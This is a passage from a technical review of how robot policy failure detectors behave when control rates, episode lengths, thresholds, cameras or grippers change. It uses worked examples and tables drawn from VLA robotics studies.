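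| Robot | Commands per second | Movement per command at 10 cm/s | Time covered by 50 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google robot | 3 | 33 mm | 17 s |
| WidowX | 5 | 20 mm | 10 s |
| LIBERO's simulated arm, UR5 | 20 | 5 mm | 2.5 s |
| Humanoid arm | 30 | 3.3 mm | 1.7 s |
| ALOHA | 50 | 2 mm | 1 s |

Parts of the same robot can also run at different rates. The UR5's cameras run at 90 Hz and its controllers at 125 Hz. A detector that scores every camera frame produces 4.5 scores per command. The software in *SAIL* can speed up or slow down execution during a task, so the command rate may vary even on a single robot.

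### Smaller steps at higher rates

Suppose two robots move the hand along the same path at the same speed, one with 5 commands per second and the other with 50. At speed $v$ and control frequency $f$, each command moves the hand by about $v/f$, so the faster clock divides each displacement by 10 and its square by 100. Jerk scores use a third difference, which combines four successive positions:

$$x_{k+3}-3x_{k+2}+3x_{k+1}-x_k \approx \frac{1}{f^3}\,\frac{d^3x}{dt^3}$$

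Unless the detector divides by the cube of the time step, this number falls by a factor of 1,000.

By the same reasoning, if actions are displacements, TCE falls by a factor of 100. ACM falls by a factor of 10 if the chunk keeps the same number of actions, but by a factor of only 3.2 if it keeps the same duration, because it contains ten times as many actions. The version of TCE for policies that predict one action at a time falls by a factor of 10,000, because the change between consecutive displacements is already a second difference.

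Dividing each difference by the right power of the time step removes these factors for smooth motion, but not for noise, which doesn't shrink with the time step. If a hand swings 10 centimeters either way every four seconds, the third difference of its position peaks at about 3 millimeters at 5 Hz and 0.003 millimeters at 50 Hz. Independent noise of 0.1 millimeters on each command adds about 0.45 millimeters at both rates. The jerk score mostly measures movement at 5 Hz and almost entirely noise at 50 Hz. Rescaling multiplies movement and noise by the same factor, so it can't correct this, and the noise may distort the ranking of rollouts as well as the threshold. Smoothing the faster robot's commands and resampling them at 5 Hz before taking differences would be safer.

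*Flash ALOHA* (2026) compares ways to speed up a policy for the two-armed ALOHA 2. The baseline policy predicts 50 joint targets, which last one second at 50 Hz. One faster variant sends the same targets at 100 Hz, and another stays at 50 Hz but skips every other target, so both finish the chunk in half a second. Sending the targets at 100 Hz leaves the difference between successive commands unchanged, while skipping targets roughly doubles it and multiplies the third difference by about eight. A detector that calculates jerk from raw commands without accounting for the control rate would therefore give very different scores to two robots trying to follow the same path at the same speed.

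A new control rate usually changes the robot's behavior too. Cui and colleagues ran VLA models trained at 20 Hz at five other rates, from 5 to 100 Hz. Averaged over those rates, π0.5 succeeded in 85% of episodes, compared with 97% at the original rate. X-VLA fell from 98% to 56%, and Cosmos Policy from 97% to 42%. X-VLA's absolute targets had protected it against changes in controller gain, both in this study and in the tests by Hwang and colleagues, but did not protect it against a change of rate, perhaps because at 100 Hz the arm has only a fifth of the usual time to reach each target. These success rates don't show how any failure score changed, but they suggest that multiplying a threshold by a power of the frequency will often not be enough.

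Designers of cross-embodiment policies already account for different control rates. *RDT-1B* (2024), a policy for two-armed robots pre-trained on 46 datasets, takes the control frequency as an input. *LaWAM* (2026) labels each action with its time in seconds and varies the number of actions per chunk so that chunks from 5 Hz and 20 Hz robots cover the same period. Without such information, the same history of observations and actions can require different next actions at different control rates. A learned failure detector faces a similar ambiguity, since a 5-millimeter step means a speed of 2.5 centimeters per second at 5 Hz and 25 centimeters per second at 50 Hz. The detector could also take the control frequency or action times as inputs.

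### Filters that count samples

Many detectors smooth their scores over a fixed number of samples, so the time the smoothing covers depends on the sampling rate. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts the robot's next camera images and joint readings, and takes the model's uncertainty about its prediction as the failure score. The detector smooths this score with a triangular filter 50 samples long, which gives the newest samples the most weight, and then takes the maximum over the trajectory. If the detector scores every frame, the filter covers 2 seconds of the simulated PushT videos, which run at 25 frames per second, and about 0.8 seconds of the real two-armed robot's videos, which run at about 60. The same filter would cover 10 seconds at 5 Hz and 1 second at 50 Hz.

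The difference can hide a failure. Suppose the score jumps from zero for exactly one second, then drops back to zero. At 50 Hz, the jump fills the filter, and the smoothed score reaches the jump's full height. At 5 Hz, it fills only five of the fifty places, and the smoothed score never exceeds 19% of that height. If the jump lasts, the smoothed score eventually reaches full height at both rates, but it takes 3 seconds to reach half height at 5 Hz, compared with 0.3 seconds at 50 Hz.

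Slow computation has the same effect as a low control rate. Ward and colleagues report that all their methods run above 9 Hz, which they consider fast enough for their robot. If a live detector produced only 9 scores per second, 50 samples would cover 5.6 seconds, and a threshold set on recordings scored at 60 frames per second would no longer apply.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) partly corrects for differences in frame spacing. Its detector tracks how long certain internal features of a policy stay active, using windows of 4, 16 and 64 frames. For LingBot-VLA, a policy whose frames are ten robot steps apart, it uses windows of 1, 4 and 16 frames instead. These shorter windows still cover 10, 40 and 160 robot steps, 2.5 times as many as the original windows cover at one frame per step. Setting the windows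 in seconds rather than frames would avoid this mismatch.

### More checks, more false alarms

Every extra check is another chance of a false alarm, even if no single score changes. Let $p$ be the chance that a successful rollout's score exceeds the threshold at one check. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $m$ checks is

$$1-(1-p)^m.$$

Suppose each check independently raises a false alarm with probability $p$. If a threshold gives a false alarm in 10% of 50-check episodes, then $(1-p)^{50}=0.9$. In 500-check episodes, the same threshold gives a false alarm in $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, of episodes. A threshold set for 10% over 500 checks gives about 1% over 50, and it will probably miss more failures than necessary in the shorter episodes.

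At the other extreme, all checks in a rollout could be perfectly correlated, so that a rollout exceeds the threshold at every check or at none. The false-alarm rate stays at 10% however often the detector checks. Real scores lie between these extremes. If scores are normally distributed and any two checks in a rollout have a correlation of 0.5, going from 50 to 500 checks raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 28%.

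Scores from closely spaced checks are highly correlated, because two camera images taken 20 milliseconds apart are nearly identical. For a smooth score, the task's length in seconds therefore matters more than the number of checks. If a score takes a new independent value once a second, checking it 50 times a second instead of 5 adds no false alarms. But if its false-alarm rate is 10% on a ten-second task, the rate will be 65% for a robot that needs 100 seconds. Detectors such as Sentinel and FIPER draw new random action samples at every policy call, which adds fresh noise to each score, so extra checks cause more false alarms than they would with a smooth score. An engineer can estimate the effect before changing robots by rescoring old successful rollouts at every other check or every tenth check and counting how many still cross the threshold.

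When a detector reads action chunks or features computed once per policy call, the number of checks in an episode depends on how many actions the robot executes between calls. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) tested three policies on the same simulated LIBERO robot. π0 predicts 50 actions and π0-FAST predicts 10, but both execute only five before the next call. OpenVLA predicts and executes one. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) ran two more policies on LIBERO and executed every chunk in full. The table applies the independence formula to a rollout of 500 control steps, using a threshold set for 10% false alarms over 50 calls.

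| Policy | Actions predicted | Actions executed | Time between calls at 20 Hz | Calls in 500 steps | False alarms if calls are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 s | 50 | 10% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 8 | 8 | 0.4 s | 63 | 12% |
| π0 | 50 | 5 | 0.25 s | 100 | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 10 | 5 | 0.25 s | 100 | 19% |
| OpenVLA | 1 | 1 | 0.05 s | 500 | 65% |

The last column isolates the number of checks. In practice each policy would also produce different scores.

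The length of the predicted chunk doesn't affect the count, but it limits how many actions a consistency score can compare. Ma and colleagues compare five overlapping actions for both π0 and π0-FAST, and for OpenVLA they use the change between consecutive actions instead. They also smooth the detector's training signals with a moving average that keeps 80% of its old value at each call. An old value's influence halves after about three calls, which is 0.8 seconds with π0 and 0.16 seconds with OpenVLA.

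A policy update can change the number of checks on a real robot too. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) studies runs of SO-101 arms recorded at 20 frames per second. SmolVLA predicts a new chunk every 50 frames, MolmoAct 2 every 30, and π0 and π0.5 every 25. A one-minute run on the same kind of arm therefore contains 24, 40 or 48 policy calls, depending on the policy. A slower control rate makes checks less frequent for any policy that executes a fixed number of actions per call. With eight actions per call, the detector gets a new score every 0.4 seconds at 20 Hz but only every 1.6 seconds at 5 Hz.

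Within a single dataset, from Ward and colleagues, the two-armed robot's recordings last from 18 seconds to 3 minutes, or roughly 1,100 to 10,800 frames. Conformal calibration handles that variation if the new rollouts have the same mix of lengths. A robot that performs mostly three-minute tasks would probably get more false alarms than the rate set in calibration.

### Thresholds that follow the task

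A threshold that varies over a rollout must be matched to the robot's progress, and most detectors do this by counting steps. Suppose that on a 10 Hz robot, successful rollouts score about 1 while the arm approaches an object and about 4 while it grasps it, from step 50 to step 70. The threshold is set to 5 during the grasp and 2 the rest of the time. A 20 Hz robot that makes the same motion in the same number of seconds grasps from step 100 to step 140, when the threshold is 2, so every successful grasp sets off a false alarm. From step 50 to step 70, this robot is still approaching the object but the threshold is 5, so the detector misses a score of 3 that should raise an alarm during the approach.

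The threshold band may also end before the task does. The guarantee that Römer and colleagues derive for FIPER covers successful rollouts only up to the maximum length for which they set thresholds. A higher control rate or a slower arm can make ordinary successful rollouts exceed that length.

Measuring time in seconds fixes the 20 Hz example but does not help when a robot moves more slowly. Lee and Har use a constant threshold because, they argue, new conditions can change execution speed and task progress, which makes it unreliable to match calibration and test rollouts step by step. They did not test a time-varying band, so they have not measured whether a constant threshold works better. When the timing does match, a constant threshold can do worse. In the FIPER comparison, it caught fewer failures than the band. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026)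 also uses constant thresholds, but sets one for each task, so at least tasks of different lengths do not share a threshold.

A constant threshold avoids misalignment but can still fail if the scores shift. Lee and Har calibrated several detectors on ordinary LIBERO tasks, then applied the thresholds to versions with the same robot but altered surroundings. On one set of tasks, a score based on distance from familiar features separated failures from successes very well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But at the old threshold, its balanced accuracy was only 0.68, where balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm.

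Another option is normalized time, $t/T$, which runs from 0 to 1. Jadhav and colleagues give it to their detector as an input. In simulation, $T$ is the task's step limit, which the experimenter chooses and may not match how long the task takes. A grasp 5 seconds into a run has a normalized time of 0.25 with a 20-second timeout but 0.08 with a 60-second one. For real runs, they set $T$ to the length of the longest recorded run of the task, and they acknowledge that this would not be known in advance during live operation. Removing the input lowered the AUROC there by only about 0.001.

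Dividing elapsed time by the typical duration of a successful rollout on the same robot makes more sense. But this requires successful rollouts from the new robot, and it works only if every phase of the task stretches by the same factor. If the new robot approaches slowly but grasps quickly, the phases would still be misaligned. The table shows which methods compare the right phases of a task after each of three changes.

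| The threshold depends on | Control rate doubles, motion unchanged | Robot moves at half speed | Timeout triples, motion unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant) | No phases to match | No phases to match | No phases to match |
| Step number | Wrong phase | Wrong phase | Right phase |
| Seconds | Right phase | Wrong phase | Right phase |
| Fraction of a timeout in seconds | Right phase | Wrong phase unless the timeout doubles | Wrong phase |
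| Fraction of typical success time | Right phase | Right phase if all phases slow equally | Right phase |

### One score for the whole episode

A constant threshold calibrated on each rollout's maximum score does not require matching steps between rollouts. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) tests this idea on a different problem, in which a simulated agent follows written directions through a building. At each step, conformal calibration produces a set of plausible next moves that should contain the correct one. If the set is large, the agent can ask for help.

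The ordinary method pools the steps of all calibration episodes as if they were independent examples, but steps from the same episode depend on one another, and long episodes count for more. ENCP divides each score by a factor between 1 and 2 that grows as the policy becomes less confident, then keeps only the highest score that any correct move received in each episode. If whole episodes are exchangeable, the prediction sets have at least the target probability of containing the correct move at every step of a new episode, regardless of its length.

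For one navigation policy, DUET, with a 90% target, pooled calibration included the correct move at 85% of steps in new buildings and ENCP at 97%. With a 70% target, the figures were 61% and 90%. ENCP exceeds the target because it is designed to cover every step of an episode, which is harder than covering the average step. It does this by returning larger sets, which average 6.7 moves at the 90% target, compared with 2.6 for pooled calibration. The two methods also differ in their calibration unit and in how they scale the scores, so the maximum may not account for the whole gain.

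When Feliren and colleagues split similar episodes at random, coverage of whole episodes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. When they calibrated on buildings that the policy had trained on and tested in new ones, coverage stayed above the target for only one of six combinations of policy and dataset. Taking one maximum per episode handles dependence between steps and episode lengths that vary in the same way in the calibration and test sets, but it does not make episodes from a new building or robot exchangeable with the old ones.

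### How episodes end

In most simulated benchmarks, a successful rollout stops when the robot completes the task, while a failed one continues until the timeout. A detector can therefore flag failures by their length, without measuring anything about the robot's behavior. Jadhav and colleagues show this using elapsed time as the score. On the LIBERO-Spatial tasks, this score flags every failure with a false-alarm rate of 10.1%, because the alarm goes off after about 90% of successes have ended, while every failure is still running.

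To remove the advantage, they score each rollout only up to the length of the shortest recorded rollout of the same task, as *SAFE* does. Every rollout then has the same maximum elapsed time, so the AUROC of elapsed time falls to exactly 0.5. With the same cut, elapsed time also scores 0.5 on their recorded runs of real arms.

*EgoOddball* (2026) audits released sets of rollouts for this problem, using only their lengths and outcomes. In the twenty Sentinel episodes in which a robot pushes a chair, successes end between steps 12 and 24 and failures between steps 40 and 84. An alarm that always goes off at step 25 would classify all twenty correctly. This shows how much of a result duration alone could explain, although *EgoOddball* notes that it does not prove Sentinel's results come from duration. The concern is greatest for running totals, such as Sentinel's consistency score and one of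 the *SAFE* probes.

A threshold that depends partly on episode duration transfers badly. Suppose successful rollouts take 8 to 12 seconds, and the detector effectively raises an alarm after 240 steps, which is 12 seconds at 20 Hz. A 50 Hz robot working at the same speed takes 400 to 600 steps to succeed, so every success triggers a false alarm.

An alarm based on duration also comes late. Ahmed and colleagues tested a rule that raises an alarm once an attempt has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. This alarm came 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 steps for their feature-based detector. An operator may still want a timeout alarm as a backup, but a timeout doesn't require a learned detector.

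Cutting all rollouts to equal length discards failures that happen late. In one of the LingBot-VLA tasks, two arms lift a pot, and 58 of the 91 failures happen after both arms have grasped it. Ahmed and colleagues score only the opening frames, where duration gives no advantage, so most of these failures happen after the scored frames. Their detector's AUROC on this task was 0.58. In another task, an arm has to press a bell, and failing arms never reach it. These failures show in the opening frames, and the AUROC was 0.72. A low AUROC after the cut may therefore mean that failures happen late, not that the detector misses them when they happen.

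Recordings from real robots often end soon after a failure begins, because a person watching stops the robot before it can break something. In simulated OpenVLA rollouts, Ahmed and colleagues found that 64 to 66% of the frames in failed attempts came after the failure began. On their real Franka arm, where the operator stopped the robot about two seconds after the failure began, the share was 9 to 14%.

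A detector has fewer chances to catch a failure when there are fewer frames after the onset. If each check after the onset had an independent 2% chance of crossing the threshold, the detector would catch 55% of failures in 40 checks, or two seconds at 20 Hz, and nearly all of them in 400. The same score and threshold would seem to miss far more failures on the real robot only because a person standing next to it stopped the episodes early.

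The results fit this explanation. The main feature-based detector had an AUROC between 0.89 and 1.00 on the OpenVLA tasks, but only 0.70 and 0.60 on the two real tasks, with intervals that include chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the drop to the short recordings. The real tests had only 19 and 22 attempts, but when the team reduced the OpenVLA data to similar numbers, the median AUROC stayed between 0.86 and 1.00. The real robot also ran a different policy, π0.5, on different tasks, so the early stops may not explain the whole drop. Cutting off the recordings of simulated failures two seconds after the failure begins would test the explanation.

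Episode endings also affect reported detection times. Lee and Har divide an alarm's time by the length of its rollout, while *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* divides it by the length of the task's longest rollout. If the longest rollout has 84 steps, an alarm at step 21 of a 42-step failure comes at 50% by the first measure and 25% by the second. The delay in seconds after the onset of failure is a better measure for comparing robots, although someone has to mark the onset in each recording.

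## Cameras, grippers and visual features

Many failure scores are computed from camera images instead of the robot's commands, so action units affect them only indirectly. But these scores depend on features, the numbers that a neural network's image encoder computes from each image. Moving the camera or changing the gripper changes the features, even if the robot does the task just as well.

Moving a camera shifts nearly everything in the picture, and the effect on the features depends on what is in view. A new gripper changes a smaller part of the picture. A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so the new gripper alters roughly the same pixels in every frame and probably changes the features by a roughly constant amount. Without the wrist camera, a detector that joins the features of several views into one vector can't compute its score unless an engineer fills in the missing part. The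 features of a blank image could be used, but they would be unlike anything in the calibration data.

### How a constant offset changes the scores

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, compute a failure score from the features just before a VLA model's output layer. The score is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the current features $f$ lie from their training average $\mu$ and gives more weight to directions in which the training data vary little:

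$$s(f) = (f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training features. The detector computes this distance for each position in the action chunk and keeps the largest.

A made-up example with two uncorrelated features, both with mean zero, shows how an offset affects the score. Feature 1 follows the arm's position and has a standard deviation of 2. Feature 2 depends on the gripper's appearance and has a standard deviation of only 0.1, because every training image shows the same gripper. The score is $(f_1/2)^2 + (f_2/0.1)^2$, and the threshold is 6. A new gripper adds 0.5 to feature 2 in every image. The table shows one frame from each of five rollouts.

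| Rollout | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score with old gripper | Score with new gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success A | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 30.5 |
| Success B | −2 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 37.0 |
| Success C | 3 | −0.10 | 3.3 | 18.3 |
| Failure D | 8 | 0 | 16.0 | 41.0 |
| Failure E | 1 | −0.30 | 9.3 | 4.3 |

The threshold separates the two groups perfectly with the old gripper, but all three successes set off false alarms with the new one. The offset adds $(0.5/0.1)^2 = 25$ to the average score. The same offset in feature 1 would add only 0.06, because the training data vary widely in that direction. A Mahalanobis score is therefore most sensitive to changes that the training data never contained, and a new gripper is likely to be one.

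Raising the threshold would not fully fix the problem. The offset moves failure E back toward the training average, so E scores lower than every success and the AUROC drops from 1 to 0.5. Even a constant change in the features can therefore make the scores worse at ranking failures above successes, as well as making the old threshold wrong.

Other scores respond differently to the same offset. A nearest-neighbor score is the distance from the current features to the closest stored example from a successful run. If the offset is at right angles to the directions in which the stored examples vary, a distance of 0.1 becomes 0.51 and a distance of 0.4 becomes 0.64. The order stays the same, but a threshold of 0.45 now flags both. A linear probe multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so a constant offset shifts every score by the same amount, and shifting the threshold by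 that amount corrects for it. This correction may not work for probes with several layers, such as those in *SAFE*.

### Moved cameras and swapped grippers

Hwang and colleagues tested in simulation how such changes affect the policies themselves. With the original cameras, X-VLA succeeded in 116 of 120 episodes. Rotating the external camera, which views the whole scene, by 2° reduced this to 101, and rotating it by 10° reduced it to 10. Moving the external camera by 10 centimeters reduced it to 56. Rotating the wrist camera by 10° had almost no effect on X-VLA or τ0-VLA, which succeeded in 113 and 114 episodes respectively, but π0.5 fell from 108 to 63.

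If a detector raised an alarm in every episode with the rotated wrist camera, almost all its alarms would be false with X-VLA, but nearly half would be correct with π0.5. Whether an alarm is justified therefore depends on the policy as well as the size of the visual change.

The team also used simulation to separate a gripper's appearance from its physics. In one test, the wrist image showed a new gripper, the OnRobot 2FG7, while the robot kept the mechanics of its original Panda gripper. A second test combined the Panda gripper's appearance with the OnRobot's mechanics. The table gives successes out of 100 on one set of LIBERO tasks.

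| Gripper | X-VLA | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | τ0-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89 | 82 | 94 | 97 |
| New appearance, old physics | 0 | 2 | 72 | 49 |
| Old appearance, new physics | 43 | 35 | 29 | 9 |
| New appearance and physics | 0 | 1 | 16 | 13 |

X-VLA and π0.5 fail almost completely when only the camera image changes. X-VLA failed every time even with the appearance of a gripper that hides less of the scene than the original, so the blocked view alone doesn't explain the failures. Recoloring the new grippers to match the original didn't help. With the original gripper painted into the wrist image and the original physics, X-VLA succeeded in 92 of 100 episodes.

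GR00T and τ0-VLA do worse with the physics of the 2FG7 gripper than with its appearance, but this depends on the gripper as well as the policy. With a third gripper, the DH PGC-50-35, GR00T did worse with the new appearance (55 successes) than with the new physics (73). The comparison doesn't fully separate physics from appearance, because the wrist camera sits above the gripper. The 2FG7 is 42 millimeters longer than the original, so its physics also put the camera farther from the object during a grasp.

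OpenVLA, which has no wrist camera, rarely succeeded when either the gripper's appearance or its physics changed. In a test on four sets of tasks, it succeeded in 96 of 120 episodes with the original gripper, 2 with only the new appearance and 5 with only the new physics.

The appearance-only test is more informative about failure detectors. If the new appearance pushed a visual failure score over its threshold in every episode, all 100 alarms would be correct with X-VLA, but 72 of the 100 would be false with GR00T.

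### Feature shift and task success

Hwang and colleagues also measured how far the features moved, using only the first image of each episode. They matched 20 images from the new setup with 20 from the original, with the same tasks and starting positions, and averaged the cosine distance between each pair:

$$d = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\left(1-\cos\left(f_j^{\text{new}}, f_j^{\text{old}}\right)\right)$$

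This distance is 0 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. The table compares it with the change in task success across many setups. A correlation of −1 would mean that setups with larger shifts always had larger drops in task success. The figures use the wrist view, except for OpenVLA, which has only the external view.

| Policy | Setups | Correlation (95% interval) | Accuracy of a threshold on the shift | Accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome |
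|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 63 | −0.76 (−0.85 to −0.62) | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| π0.5 | 54 | −0.55 (−0.72 to −0.33) | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 49 | −0.54 (−0.74 to −0.28) | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| τ0-VLA | 49 | −0.61 (−0.76 to −0.40) | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| OpenVLA | 31 | 0.02 (−0.38 to 0.44) | 0.61 | 0.94 |

For the four policies with a wrist camera, the shift gives a useful ranking of which setups to worry about, but applying a threshold to it works much less well. The team chose a threshold using every setup but one, then used it to predict whether success would drop significantly on the remaining setup. This beat always guessing the more common outcome only for X-VLA. This is a small test of whether a visual threshold transfers to a new setup, although the score describes a whole setup rather than a single rollout.

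The external view was a poor guide for every policy. On the same episodes, its correlation was −0.38 for X-VLA and close to zero for the other three policies with wrist cameras. This is surprising for X-VLA, whose success depends heavily on the external camera's angle. The view with the most informative feature shifts need not be the one where moving the camera reduces success the most. OpenVLA's near-zero correlation could come from its lack of a wrist view, but its success dropped in 29 of the 31 setups, and it differs from the other policies in many ways.

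The shift also misses failures with physical causes. With GR00T, the wrist-view shift was 0.002 when the new gripper's physics was combined with the old appearance, and 0.004 when the original gripper was mounted on a different arm, the UR5e. The gripper change made most episodes fail, while the arm change caused no significant drop in success. Any threshold low enough to flag the gripper change would also flag the arm change. These measurements cover only the first image, before the robot moves. A detector that also scores later images might still flag an object slipping from the gripper.

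A detector can also make the opposite error and raise an alarm on a rollout that goes on to succeed. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested OpenVLA under seven kinds of change, including new camera positions, lighting, object layouts and instructions. A classifier trained on examples of both normal and changed conditions used features of the first image and the instruction to flag unfamiliar inputs. It flagged all 200 rollouts with a changed camera, although 45 of them succeeded.

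Across all seven kinds of change, the classifier flagged 1,184 of 1,400 rollouts, and 580 of the flagged ones succeeded. Used as a failure alarm, it would flag 77% of successful rollouts and miss 7% of failures. A nearest-neighbor score built without data from the changed conditions distinguished changed inputs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.95 for the classifier. Neither AUROC measures how well the method predicts failure.

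Zhu and colleagues use the flag only to decide when to run a second model, which predicts failure from the type of change, the robot's actions and later features. After 60 actions, this model's AUROC was 0.85. By then its risk estimate had risen above 0.5 at least once in 84% of failures and 51% of successes, so an alarm triggered by a single crossing of 0.5 would still cause many false alarms.

### A probe trained on one kind of image change

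*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tests whether a probe trained under one visual change works under another. OpenVLA performed five simulated tasks, with 100 episodes per condition. In one condition, a black rectangle covered part of each image, and the policy's success rate fell from 57% to 17%. Another condition, camera jitter, shifted the image sideways or vertically and filled the exposed edge with black.

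Using the covered images, the team trained a linear probe on the activations of one policy layer to recognize the steps just before a failure. Its AUROC was 0.972 on failed episodes with covered images and, without retraining, 0.689 on failed episodes with camera jitter. These figures measure whether the probe's score is higher in the last 15 steps before a failure than in earlier steps of failed episodes, so they don't show how well it separates failed rollouts from successful ones.

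The drop shows that unfamiliar image changes can worsen the ranking, but the starting figure of 0.972 is probably too high. The training and test episodes shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may partly have recognized familiar episodes. (It also trained on a 20-step window before failure instead of 15.) In a third condition, which changed the image's colors, the policy never failed in 100 episodes, which is odd because it failed 43 times with unaltered images.

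Mahato and Ren also counted warnings on unaltered images. The best probe gave 3.32 per episode, and the threshold rule explains much of this high rate. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from individual steps, so about 5% of steps exceed it by design. A warning starts after two consecutive steps above the threshold and lasts three steps. Since warnings were active for 2.63% of steps, an average episode must have had about 380 steps, of which about 19 would exceed the threshold. Calibrating on each rollout's highest score would have avoided this problem.

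The count isn't a false-alarm rate either. The team measured it on the same runs it used to set the threshold. Many of those runs probably failed, so some warnings may have been justified. While a warning was active, the robot also received a dummy command instead of the policy's action, which could have changed the rest of the episode.

### A fixed threshold under small camera jitter

Camera jitter barely worsened the threshold's performance in *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which monitors a simulated mobile robot doing household tasks. A world model predicts the features of the next images from the current image and the planned actions. A second network turns the differences between predicted and observed features into a risk score, and an alarm makes the policy revise its remaining actions. For each trained copy of the system, the team calibrated a time-varying threshold on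 400 ordinary successful rollouts, aiming to intervene unnecessarily in at most 5% of successful episodes.

They then kept this threshold and added disturbances that rarely stop the robot from succeeding. Each row of the table covers 360 episodes.

| Disturbance | Success without intervention | Unnecessary interventions | Increase over matched ordinary episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small camera jitter | 98.1% | 6.1% | 1.3 points |
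| Brief partial occlusion | 96.9% | 7.4% | 2.6 points |
| Background change | 98.6% | 5.6% | 0.8 points |
| Small displacement that corrects itself | 95.8% | 6.7% | 1.9 points |

For camera jitter, 1.3 points is about five episodes, which could easily be chance. The result is encouraging for small disturbances, and is partly due to the detector's training, which included harmless deviations as examples of normal behavior. When the team left these out, the rate of unnecessary interventions across the four disturbances rose from 6.5% to 14.8%, even though they recalibrated the threshold on ordinary rollouts. The share of failures caught in time barely changed, from 77.9% to 79.0%.

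Liu and colleagues used jitter so mild that the robot nearly always succeeded, and counted false alarms, while Mahato and Ren used stronger jitter and looked at the order of scores within failed episodes. Mahato and Ren's probe had also been trained on only one kind of altered image. Because of these differences, the contrast between the two results doesn't show that camera jitter is harmless to one kind of detector and harmful to another.

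How the score is calculated may matter too. *CheckVLA* makes a fresh prediction from each new image, so a constant offset would appear in both the prediction and the next observation and might partly cancel. It would not cancel this way in a Mahalanobis distance from a fixed training average. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and an unfamiliar image could also make the world model's predictions worse. They state that a change in sensing requires recalibration and retesting, so their result doesn't justify keeping the old threshold after permanently moving a camera.

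### Separate thresholds for each view

A detector with several cameras can give each one its own score and threshold. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this for a surgical robot with a fixed camera and a wrist camera. Its detector, FoMo-FD, uses a separate encoder for each view and learns which images normally follow recent images and commands. It computes its score from a flow model in much the same way as logpZO.

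The team calibrated a constant threshold for each view of each task on 19 successful rollouts. With $\alpha$ = 5%, the threshold is the highest score for that view in those rollouts. They tested two simulated and two real tasks, with 320 failed and 80 successful rollouts in total.

The wrist view caught 95.6% of failures and gave false alarms on 2.5% of successes, while the fixed view caught only 46.2% of failures but gave no false alarms. A better threshold would hardly have helped the fixed view. It still caught only 48.8% when the team chose thresholds afterward that allowed false alarms on up to 5% of successes in each task. Many failures happen at the tip of the instrument, where the fixed camera has a poor view.

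The fixed view is worse on only some tasks. With it, the detector caught all 40 failures in a task where the robot pulls back tissue, but only 33 of 120 in one where it places a ring over a post. Without a wrist camera, a detector might therefore be nearly as useful on one task but lose most of its value on another, even with a correctly calibrated threshold.

Combining the views didn't help much here. Raising an alarm when either score crossed its threshold caught 96.2% of failures, with false alarms still at 2.5%. But this weakens the formal guarantee, because if each view has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the combined rate can reach 10%. Guaranteeing at most 5% overall would require 2.5% per view, which takes at least 39 successful rollouts per task instead of 19.

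Even with the same robot and cameras, the source of the calibration runs matters. Huang and colleagues found that median scores were 2.2 to 8.4% lower in successful policy rollouts than in human demonstrations, and that the policy's scores were less spread out. Thresholds from the demonstrations would probably have been too high for the policy. The study shows how to calibrate camera views separately, but it doesn't measure how badly a shared threshold would perform, because the team didn't apply one view's threshold to the other.

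### Policies that adapt to new cameras

Another approach is to make the policy itself less dependent on camera placement. *VersaCamVLA* (Han, Shi et al., 2026) adds a scene encoder to π0.5 that accepts any number of camera images, along with each camera's position, direction and lens properties. The encoder combines these into a fixed number of feature vectors, which the policy uses in addition to its usual images. During training, the encoder learns features that help predict how the scene looks from other viewpoints. Much of the variety in viewpoints requires no extra effort, because the wrist cameras move with the arms.

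The table gives average success rates with four cameras, in their original positions and in new ones.

| Policy | Simulation, original | Simulation, new | Real robot, original | Real robot, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 48.9% | 32.9% | 41.7% | 13.3% |
| VersaCamVLA | 53.4% | 52.6% | 53.3% | 58.3% |

In simulation, moving the cameras lowered π0.5's success rate by 16 percentage points and VersaCamVLA's by less than one. In three tasks on the real robot, π0.5's success rate fell by 28 points, while VersaCamVLA's rose slightly, probably by chance. A single VersaCamVLA policy also succeeded 52.6 to 55.6% of the time in simulation with three to six cameras. But it needs accurate measurements of where each camera is, and Han and colleagues list uncalibrated cameras as future work.

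This study didn't measure failure scores, which can change even when task success is stable. The scene encoder always produces the same number of features, but their values can change when a camera moves. The policy may have learned to ignore this change, but it would still affect a distance or density score computed from the same features. A policy that works well with new cameras could then make false alarms more frequent, because more of the unfamiliar-looking rollouts would succeed. Comparing the scores of successful rollouts from the old and new camera positions would show whether this happens.

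## Tests of failure detectors moved from one robot to another

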